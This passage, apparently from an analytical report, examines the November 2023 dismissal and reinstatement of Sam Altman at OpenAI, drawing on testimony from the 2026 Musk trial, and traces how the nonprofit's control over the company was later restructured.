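In its announcement on 17 November, the board said that a "deliberative review process" had led it to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities (OpenAI, 2023). The announcement gave no other reason and no examples. Altman lost his seat on the board along with his job.

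Murati became interim chief executive immediately. The board praised her at length and said it expected a "seamless transition" while it searched for a permanent successor. It did not mention that she had supplied much of the evidence. Brockman lost the chair of the board but was supposed to stay at the company and report to her.

He quit that day instead, saying the board had not involved him in the decision (Fortune, 2023). SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three more people had left by Friday evening, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

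The date of the vote is slightly uncertain. OpenAI's documents put Altman's removal on 17 November, while *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a summary of the trial evidence, puts the vote on the 16th. Both could be right if the four directors voted a day before they announced the decision, but OpenAI's documents are the better source.

### The weekend: executives, Anthropic and Microsoft

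Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, but they did, and Altman and Brockman, whom the board had removed, encouraged them. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

OpenAI's executives met the directors and told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in even blunter terms, that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that at that moment his answer was "definitely" no.

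Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday Toner told the other directors on a call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who, as Sutskever recalled, were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles that he could not identify. The talks were very brief and ended without a deal.

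Sutskever said he was very unhappy about the proposal, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and Toner seemed the most supportive. After his testimony came out, Toner wrote in a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen, and that she disagreed with his recollection that the other directors supported a merger. The Institute's article also says that Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested the merger, but in the transcript he said he did not know who had made the first approach. Sutskever and Toner agree that the call took place but disagree about how seriously the board took the idea, and each is describing, years later, a conversation held during a crisis.

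Meanwhile, Murati was trying to bring Altman back, even though the board had just given her his job. Her position during these days is unclear. She had given Sutskever his screenshots, and according to the summary of her deposition, she privately supported the board's initial decision while talking to Altman about a possible return. At some point Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Fortune (2026) reported the exchange when the jury saw it. She testified that she had wanted him back because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and because the board had not followed a process anyone could trust.

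The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft, which had promised to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, said late on Sunday that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group, Fortune reported. It was also prepared to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. Altman later thanked Microsoft's leaders, who he said "were ready to welcome all of us" if he could not get his job back.

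Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also met OpenAI's board. Zilis recalled that he described Microsoft's position as "below them, above them, around them", and told the jury this terrified her because it implied complete control. By then she was no longer a director. She was not a neutral witness, since she is the mother of four of Musk's children, as RTÉ notes. After Altman's dismissal, she had sent him a sympathetic message saying she had no idea what was going on.

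### Monday: the employees' letter

On Monday about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back. The number of signatures then grew to more than 750, according to the summary of Murati's deposition. Aprill and colleagues cite a press report that 95% of the staff made the threat. If the last two figures describe the letter at the same time, OpenAI had about 790 employees.

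Sutskever signed as well, three days after voting for the dismissal, and publicly regretted his part in it, Fortune (2023) reported. Musk's lawyer later asked him whether he had been worried that weekend about losing his equity, and he said he had not. Sutskever's own lawyer told him not to say what it had been worth. At the trial, he estimated that his stake was then worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

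Many other employees stood to gain from a quick return to normal. In September OpenAI had been seeking a valuation of up to $90 billion in a tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees and other shareholders in a private company can sell their shares to investors. Press reports during the crisis put the valuation at $86 billion and said the sale was in jeopardy, so employees who had expected to sell some of their shares could not be sure of a buyer. OpenAI eventually gave its staff an extra month to decide whether to sell, and completed the deal early in 2024 at a reported valuation of at least $80 billion.

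### Tuesday and Wednesday: the settlement

The talks went on through Tuesday. Altman credited Shear with a "key and constructive role" in them and thanked several outsiders who had helped, including Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. OpenAI dates the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman to 21 November, and the press reported it on the 22nd. Shear said he was "deeply pleased" and called the deal the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved".

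Taylor became chair of a new three-person board with Summers and D'Angelo.

| Director on 16 November | Role in the dismissal | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Dismissed | Chief executive again, but not a director until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | Not consulted; removed from the board | President again, but not a director |
| Ilya Sutskever | Voted for it | Left the board; future at the company under discussion |
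| Adam D'Angelo | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Voted for it | Left the board |

Altman got his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. In exchange, he returned without his own board seat, the fourth director stayed, and the new board would oversee an independent review of what had happened. Aprill and colleagues presumed that the two new directors were friendlier to Altman and the employees than the people they replaced.

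Under the bylaws, only serving directors could elect new ones. If those rules were still in force, only the old directors could have elected their successors, Taylor and Summers. Accounts of how willingly they did so differ in tone. Altman wrote of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner "working with us to come to this solution", and Sutskever accepted a lawyer's statement that the board had "agreed to resign". Zilis spoke of directors being "expelled".

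Altman confirmed the terms in a message to staff on 29 November, which OpenAI published alongside one from Taylor. Murati became chief technology officer again, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. Pachocki and two other researchers who had left were back, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

### The WilmerHale review

A committee made up of Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December to carry it out. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

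WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board led to the dismissal, and that the board's statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons. It found that the board acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. They believed that dismissing him would reduce the company's management problems and did not expect it to destabilize the company. Taylor added that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

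After receiving the findings, the new board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman became a director again. The board also elected three new members, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

The committee that supervised the review consisted of the two people who joined the board in the deal that restored Altman. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but had been too far removed from the review to judge it. Zilis told the jury her main concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Her complaint is hard to answer without the full report. But some published findings were awkward for Altman, particularly the finding that the board's public statement about him had been accurate.

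### Was the dismissal about safety?

News reports in November 2023 often presented the dispute as a conflict between commercial growth and AI safety. The New York Times, which Aprill and colleagues quote, reported that some directors thought Altman was too focused on expansion. WilmerHale found that the decision to dismiss him did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. Toner had also denied on 29 November 2023 that the board wanted to slow OpenAI down. She said the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company".

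This distinction looked less clear at the trial. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model had to be reviewed by an internal safety board. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer, who had been paid at least $300,000 for his work on the case, testified that no board could accept such conduct if proved. But Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed. His information came from Murati, and he had not spoken to the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misrepresented.

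McCauley connected the two issues, saying she had doubted whether the nonprofit's board was exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". On her account, the directors needed to be able to rely on what Altman told them because a product might one day be dangerous, whether or not they believed any existing product was. This is compatible with WilmerHale's findings and with what Toner said at the time, and is probably the best short description of the directors' motive.

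### What the witnesses said in 2026

Toner told the jury in recorded testimony that there was "no single cause" for the dismissal. The directors had talked about "a pattern of behavior", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, and the process had started when Sutskever brought her his concerns. Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. She said her problems with him continued after he returned.

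Reports of Sutskever's evidence at the trial differ on what he had been doing for about a year. RTÉ wrote that he had spent the time gathering evidence against Altman for the directors. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he had been thinking about his concerns. His earlier deposition fits Bloomberg's version better. In it, he said that "planning" was the wrong word for what he had been doing, and that he collected the screenshots only after the independent directors asked for them. He also called the board's process "rushed" and blamed its members' inexperience "in board matters".

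Altman disputed the central charge. He told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and criticized how the board had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said.

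## Why did the board's legal authority give way?

The directors had the legal power to keep Altman out. On the evidence now public, they let him return mainly because almost the whole staff threatened to leave and Microsoft had promised to hire them. The board's own mistakes helped unite the staff against it. The witnesses of 2026 disagreed about whether Altman deserved to lose his job, but that disagreement doesn't explain how he got it back.

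There is little direct evidence of the directors' thinking. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever why the board had agreed to resign and restore Altman, but the released pages of *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* don't include an answer. Toner's trial testimony is the most direct explanation so far from any of the four directors.

### What the employees stood to lose

Salaries at OpenAI typically started at $300,000, with stock worth $2 million over four years, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*, which drew on reporting by Business Insider. Some people got much more. A share sale completed in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before, so stock granted at the earlier price had nearly tripled in value.

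Altman's dismissal put that gain in doubt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' stock and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero. One employee, quoted anonymously by Business Insider, admitted that Altman was "not the best CEO" but said that millions of dollars were at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*.

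Employees had other motives besides money. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. GeekWire, a technology news site, found his email among more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. Some employees probably also thought that OpenAI would serve its mission better under Altman. And once most people had signed the letter, anyone who refused risked standing out, though no one can say how many signed for that reason.

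The letter's signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, as Fortune (2023) reported, which did not commit anyone to leave. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) describes the revolt as "informal unionization without the actual union" and suggests that it could embolden employees elsewhere to defy their boards. OpenAI's staff needed only a letter that everyone could sign over a weekend and a credible prospect of jobs elsewhere, whereas a union would have had to organize a strike.

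### Why Microsoft's offer made the threat believable

An example with invented numbers shows how much an outside offer matters. An employee will forfeit $1 million in promised stock if she leaves now. If she stays, the stock loses value in proportion to the share of her colleagues who leave. An ordinary new job would replace $300,000 of it, so leaving would cost her $700,000. A matching offer would replace all of it, but she would pay $100,000 to avoid working for the company that made the offer.

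| Share of colleagues leaving | Her loss if she stays | Her loss if she leaves for an ordinary job | Her loss if she leaves with a matching offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $700,000 | $100,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $700,000 | $100,000 |
| 15% | $150,000 | $700,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $700,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $800,000 | $700,000 | $100,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $700,000 | $100,000 |

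Without the matching offer, she should leave only if she expects more than 70% of her colleagues to go. The offer lowers that threshold to 10%.

Suppose 15% of the staff are so loyal to the dismissed chief executive that they will leave whatever it costs them. If the others can get only ordinary jobs, they stay, because leaving would cost them $700,000 and staying costs $150,000. The company carries on without the 15%. If the matching offer is open to everyone, the others do better to leave as well. Each departure makes staying more expensive for those who remain, so the company could lose nearly everyone.

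A signed letter strengthens the threat because it shows employees what their colleagues are thinking. Suppose 95% of the staff sign, and an employee believes that only one signatory in eight will actually leave. She then expects about 12% of the staff to leave, which is still enough to make leaving the better choice for her.

An employee who threatened to leave would most like the old chief executive to return and everyone to stay, since she would then lose nothing. So the threat could be serious even though many of the people making it hoped never to carry it out. A former OpenAI employee called it "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", and several others said they had not wanted to join Microsoft. But the board could only find out whether they were bluffing by risking the company.

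By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to carry out its offer, and were ready to file the papers on Monday morning. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed in a deposition that hiring OpenAI's team would have cost roughly $25 billion, including stock that employees had not yet earned. At the trial, he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). Even the lower figure averages about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 790 employees, though senior people would presumably have received far more than the rest.

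Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said Microsoft's involvement made the employees' threats much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner has a reason to emphasize Microsoft's part, since the other main explanation is that she and her colleagues handled the dismissal badly. But Nadella's account is compatible with hers. He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, but his offer made such a demand unnecessary. He said he wanted to stop OpenAI's people from starting a new company or joining a competitor, and told the jury, "We wanted to hang on to the band," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

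### What the board would have controlled

If 95% of the staff had left, OpenAI would have had about 40 employees left. It would still have owned its name, its models and its contracts with customers. The directors could have refused to train or release anything new, and nobody else could lawfully have given orders in their place.

Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Microsoft is not known to have threatened this in November 2023, and some of its own customers relied on OpenAI's models. Still, a board left with 40 employees could hardly have switched suppliers quickly.

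Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have kept using that technology after hiring the people who built it. This was the background to the remark that had frightened Zilis, in which Nadella described Microsoft as being below, above and around OpenAI. He explained at the trial that "below" meant computing power, "around" meant the interface through which other software uses OpenAI's models, and "above" meant Microsoft products such as Copilot (Field and Lopatto, 2026). He said he was trying to reassure people who feared that everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared. If he was right that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI, the directors had little to threaten it with.

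Microsoft could probably also have blocked one of the directors' few alternatives, a merger with Anthropic, which Toner called "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Under terms in a 2019 internal OpenAI memo described by GeekWire, investors in the for-profit partnership could vote on any merger or dissolution in proportion to the money they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. If the same terms applied to a deal with Anthropic in 2023, the deal would have needed the consent of Microsoft, which was trying to keep OpenAI's staff away from competitors. The board could dismiss Altman without asking Microsoft, but it had less freedom to decide what happened next.

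### How much was the board's own fault?

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would take over. She phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. The board had not consulted investors or customers beforehand, or looked at Altman's and Brockman's personnel files.

The board then failed to explain itself. Nadella testified that he could not get clear reasons from the directors, suspected that jealousy had played a part, and regarded the affair as "amateur city". He was not neutral, but employees had the same problem. The board was asking them to risk a great deal of money because of one sentence about Altman's candor. The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect Murati, who had supplied most of their evidence, but they were unlikely to persuade many people without it.

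The lack of an accepted successor further weakened the board's position. Murati wanted Altman back, and Shear arrived as an outsider in the middle of a revolt. The directors also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive, which probably did not reassure employees who had stayed at OpenAI when he left to found a rival.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the structure itself contributed to these mistakes. A nonprofit board with no stockholders, far from the company's daily work, may not have foreseen how employees and Microsoft would react. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about this. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because Sutskever worked at OpenAI every day and still expected the staff not to feel strongly either way.

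Secrecy helped the directors win the vote to dismiss Altman, though it weakened them afterwards. To get Microsoft's support and find a willing successor first, they would have had to tell more people, any of whom might have warned him. Altman and Sutskever had recently discussed whether Toner should leave the board. Replacing her with an ally of Altman would have left his critics with three votes out of six, too few to dismiss him.

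The directors could have prepared without giving the plan away, by writing a fuller explanation with examples and working out how they might protect the employees' share sale. This might have made the revolt smaller, and without Microsoft's offer the board might have survived even a large one. The board's mistakes best explain why the staff united so quickly, and Microsoft's offer best explains why this was so dangerous to the board.

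### Did the board lose, or did it settle?

No court ruled against the directors, and no stockholders voted them out. Altman said he returned at the board's invitation, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors. The nonprofit kept control of the business after the crisis.

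The votes support this reading. If rehiring Altman needed the votes of three of the four remaining directors, any two could have kept him out indefinitely. Sutskever had changed sides by Monday, but at least two of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner must also have agreed to his return.

The directors also won concessions in exchange, because Altman needed their votes to return lawfully. He came back without a board seat and faced a review. In text messages from the final day of talks, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned him that his future "would be decided by Larry", meaning Larry Summers, and called this too risky. Altman disliked the terms but said he would accept them to save the company.

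The same messages show that Microsoft influenced the choice of new directors. Altman asked Nadella and Scott about candidates, and they objected to some. Nadella testified that he opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had been on Amazon's board, because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, became a director the following March. According to GeekWire's report from the courtroom, Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. He said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

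Musk's lawyers chose which messages to file, so others might make Microsoft's part look smaller. But Nadella confirmed the main facts under oath. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no legal right to choose directors, yet Nadella screened candidates for the nonprofit's board. The directors kept the nonprofit's power intact but handed it to people acceptable to Altman, whom they had dismissed, and to Microsoft, his most important backer. It is fair to call this a settlement, but the directors negotiated it from a weak position.

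*OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (Governance Intelligence, 2026) reports that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn of the opposite danger, that governance at OpenAI and Anthropic lets unelected directors override investors for the sake of a social mission. The events of November 2023 give that worry some support, because four OpenAI directors put billions of dollars at risk without consulting investors. But they also show that investors without a vote may have other ways to get what they want.

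### Could the directors have held on?

Waiting might have worked. Many employees did not want to work at Microsoft, and Nadella described hiring them as "definitely not my preferred thing". Hiring them would have cost Microsoft at least $25 billion, on top of whatever it lost on its $13 billion investment in OpenAI. With time, some employees might have calmed down, and Microsoft might have agreed to work with Shear.

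But the directors would have needed the staff to stay while they waited. In the invented example, once more than 10% of the staff leave, many others follow, and the board cannot reverse the departures. Microsoft was also better placed to wait because it had the money, the servers and the licence, while OpenAI's customers could start looking for another supplier at any time.

The board's other option was to let OpenAI fall apart. Sutskever recalled that Toner had called this consistent with the mission. In principle she could be right, because the mission doesn't require OpenAI to exist. If a company is building something dangerous and its leaders can't be trusted, people who care only about the mission might prefer that the company not exist.

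But this helps only if the collapse stops or slows the dangerous work. If OpenAI's researchers had scattered among many employers, the work might have slowed for a year or more. Microsoft's offer would have kept most of them together, with computing power and a licence to what they had already built. They would have worked for a company whose chief executive testified to a duty to maximize profit, and the nonprofit would have had no say over their work. The directors could therefore have decided that keeping OpenAI whole under Altman was the least bad outcome for the mission. That would fit Toner's statement that the offer changed their view of how to pursue it. On this account, they gave way both because they were losing and because they cared about the mission.

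Soon after the crisis, Roberto Tallarita, a professor of corporate governance, published *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he concludes that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a board to "pull the plug", and that only governments can regulate such a risk. The events at OpenAI suggest that even acting early may not be enough, because staff can take their skills to a company the board doesn't control, whereas a government can bind both companies.

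### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments over time. Suppose a company avoids a profitable but polluting method, and a bidder who plans to use it offers stockholders a high price. Each small stockholder may dislike pollution but knows that one sale won't decide the outcome, so most sell. Directors who want to keep control expect this and adopt the polluting method themselves. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize profit.

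The usual way to protect a company's mission is to move power away from stockholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the two companies may have "solved for the wrong variable", because they also gave large amounts of stock to employees and technology suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Unhappy stockholders can usually only sell their shares, but engineers can also stop working and cloud suppliers can cut off service. The company can't easily replace either group.

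The employee in the invented example is much like Hart and Zingales's stockholder. Her own departure would barely affect the company, so she has little reason to feel responsible for what happens if everyone leaves.

The theory explains the employees' power better than it explains their aims. According to the chapter, stock makes employees favor risky and profitable strategies, whereas people on salaries prefer stability. But in November 2023 Altman's return was the stable choice. An employee with no stock would also have feared for her job, and might well have signed the letter. Since WilmerHale found that concerns about safety had not caused the dismissal, reversing it did not clearly put profit ahead of safety. What the new directors did with their power over the following years is better evidence of drift.

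### Do the same conditions hold in 2026?

Employees' stock is easier to sell at Anthropic than it was at OpenAI in 2023. Since the listing, employees can sell shares they have earned on the open market, subject to any temporary restrictions. An employee who has sold some of her shares has less to lose in a crisis than one waiting for a sale that the board has just put in doubt, which might make her more patient with the Trust. But everyone could also see from the share price, within minutes, what a decision by the Trust had cost them. Stock that employees have yet to earn still ties them to the company, and a competitor can still offer to replace it. OpenAI was still private in May 2026, with a listing expected later that year. Its staff depended on company-arranged sales, though it had begun moving towards more frequent ones.

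OpenAI depends less on Microsoft for computing power than it once did. It signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business in November 2025. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that OpenAI had relied on a single provider three years earlier and now worked with several. Microsoft could no longer paralyze OpenAI just by turning off its own servers. But OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, but it could still be useful if OpenAI's staff ever moved to Microsoft.

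Two of Anthropic's large investors, Amazon and Google, also sell it cloud computing, so Anthropic should be less exposed to a threat from any one supplier than OpenAI was in 2023. It faces a different kind of pressure, because it has to keep earning enough to pay for commitments of about $895 billion. Its exposure also depends on whether any supplier has rights that would let it continue developing Claude with Anthropic's former staff, as Microsoft could have done with OpenAI's models.

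Matching all employees' stock would now be much harder. Microsoft's $25 billion was about 29% of OpenAI's reported value at the time. The same share would be about $320 billion for Anthropic at its offer price, and about $250 billion for OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in early 2026. These comparisons are rough because the proportion of stock that employees have yet to earn may have changed, but few companies could make such an offer over a weekend.

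But a competitor might not need to hire everyone. If a few hundred researchers are enough to build the next model, an offer to them alone could make the rest of the staff doubt the company's future. Leaders who fall out with a guardian can also start again elsewhere, as Sutskever did in 2024, when he left OpenAI in May and announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

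## How has OpenAI's nonprofit control been rewritten since 2023?

The nonprofit still chooses the directors of OpenAI's business, but it no longer manages that business or has a right to all profit above a cap. It gave up these rights in exchange for 26% of the company's stock and commitments that OpenAI made to two state attorneys general. Investors cannot take away the nonprofit's power to choose directors, even by unanimous vote. The nonprofit's own board can give up that power without the attorneys general's consent, but it must notify them first.

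The directors who took over after November 2023 at first proposed to give up far more.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024 the press reported that Sam Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit's board and receive billions of dollars in equity, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. OpenAI's plan, published that December, would turn the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and no cap on profits. The nonprofit would own a significant stake but no longer control the business, and it would hire staff to run charitable projects in health care, education and science.

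Fried and Reiter (2026) report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit company with an uncapped one. By their account, the condition did not cover who appointed the directors, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI also proposed to end nonprofit control. They suspect that OpenAI hoped to reduce the power of its guardians.

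In April 2025 Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose organizers included former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, asked the attorneys general to stop the plan. The campaign's *An Open Letter* pointed out that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, not to build it. The campaigners argued that control over how AGI is developed was so important to this purpose that the directors would breach their duty by giving up that control at any price. Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins.

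The consumer group Public Citizen thought the nonprofit had already lost control in practice. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, which opposed a later proposal to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, the group argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the business would still become a PBC and drop the cap. OpenAI told its employees that it had changed the plan after talking to civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. According to Fried and Reiter, it would have needed the attorneys general's approval to end nonprofit control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) likewise credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings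 and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta's office that a petition against the restructuring contained "serious misconceptions" and that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

The campaigners at Not For Private Gain still objected. The old company's operating agreement required directors to put the mission above everything else. Directors of a public benefit corporation must by default weigh the mission against profit, and a nonprofit that only picks those directors has less control than one whose own board runs the business.

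The attorneys general accepted part of this argument. Under the charter that OpenAI Group PBC filed on 28 October 2025, directors must consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". On every other subject, they balance interests as the directors of any PBC do. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) expresses regret that the stricter rule does not explicitly cover other conflicts between money and the mission, such as lobbying. If OpenAI lobbied against a law on dangerous AI models, its directors could probably consider the effect on profits, even though the law might matter more to the mission than the release of any one model.

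### Shares, votes and directors

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N common stock, rather than from its 26% stake. Class N gives it the sole right to appoint directors. (Anthropic's Class N stock is unrelated and has no vote.) OpenAI's charter authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The single share above the round number may well be the Foundation's Class N share.

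The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can other stockholders. According to Fried and Reiter, the other stockholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote that excludes the Foundation's shares. Not For Private Gain cites the same article of the charter but describes a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders, which would seem to include the Foundation's shares.

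Whether or not the Foundation's shares count, investors could not remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep unless Microsoft joined them, assuming each share carries one vote and the stakes are as they were in October 2025. If the Foundation's shares don't count, Microsoft has 36.5% of the remaining votes, more than the third it needs to block a removal. If they do count and the Foundation is opposed, investors other than Microsoft have only 47%, short of the required two-thirds.

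Even then, the stockholders could not choose the replacement. On a board of seven they could remove two directors, and the Foundation could fill both seats with people who held the same views. But directors who want to keep their seats might avoid provoking stockholders who can remove them.

A larger problem is that if the Foundation's directors removed the company's board, they would mostly be removing themselves. At first, all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, also sat on that board. Not For Private Gain warns that if these people are loyal mainly to the company, the power to hire and fire its directors would be "effectively meaningless". That power might even serve the executives, since special voting rights also keep out hostile buyers. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such rights for the nonprofit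 to fend off a takeover by Musk.

The directors also adopted bylaws in October 2025 that make it harder to dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal now requires a two-thirds vote of the company's nonemployee directors instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, according to Shopifreaks' report on an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness. Schizer calculated that Altman would need the support of only two other directors to keep his job. That is consistent with a two-thirds vote of all seven voting directors, including Altman. If only the six nonemployee directors vote, four votes would be enough to dismiss him, so he would need three supporters.

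The Foundation's board could get around this rule by replacing the company directors who support the chief executive, then letting the new company board vote. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, five of its original eight directors could do this. They would be acting against colleagues they sit with on both boards, and the process would take longer than the 2023 dismissal.

### What the nonprofit got for the profit cap

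In May 2025, OpenAI said that its 2019 cap on investors' profits, which sent everything above the cap to the nonprofit, had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This is an odd reason to remove the cap, because if competition keeps profits ordinary, the cap never takes effect. Investors would benefit from its removal only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

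In exchange, the nonprofit got a much larger share of ordinary profits. Press reports had put its stake at about 2% in 2023. In January 2025 the stake under discussion was worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain puts at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. The final stake of 26% was worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit's board, OpenAI's investors and the two attorneys general all accepted the exchange. Delaware hired an investment bank, Moelis, to study the terms, and California agreed partly because OpenAI represented that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit.

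A hypothetical example shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. It assumes that the caps of all investors and employees add up to $1 trillion, and it leaves out the nonprofit's old 2% stake and any later sales of new shares.

| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
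| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit is better off with stock only if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. So it gave up the largest gains, which the cap was meant to secure for it, in exchange for money it was much more likely to receive. OpenAI has not disclosed the real caps, so outsiders can't calculate the actual threshold.

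The Foundation also received a warrant, which partly makes up for the loss by giving it a right to more shares if the company does well enough. OpenAI says the share price must have risen more than tenfold "after 15 years", and has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain interprets the condition as a tenfold rise at any time within 15 years, and raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed over caution. The Foundation has less reason to hurry if the price is tested only at the end of the period.

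By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). In March the Foundation had said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of the stake's value.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

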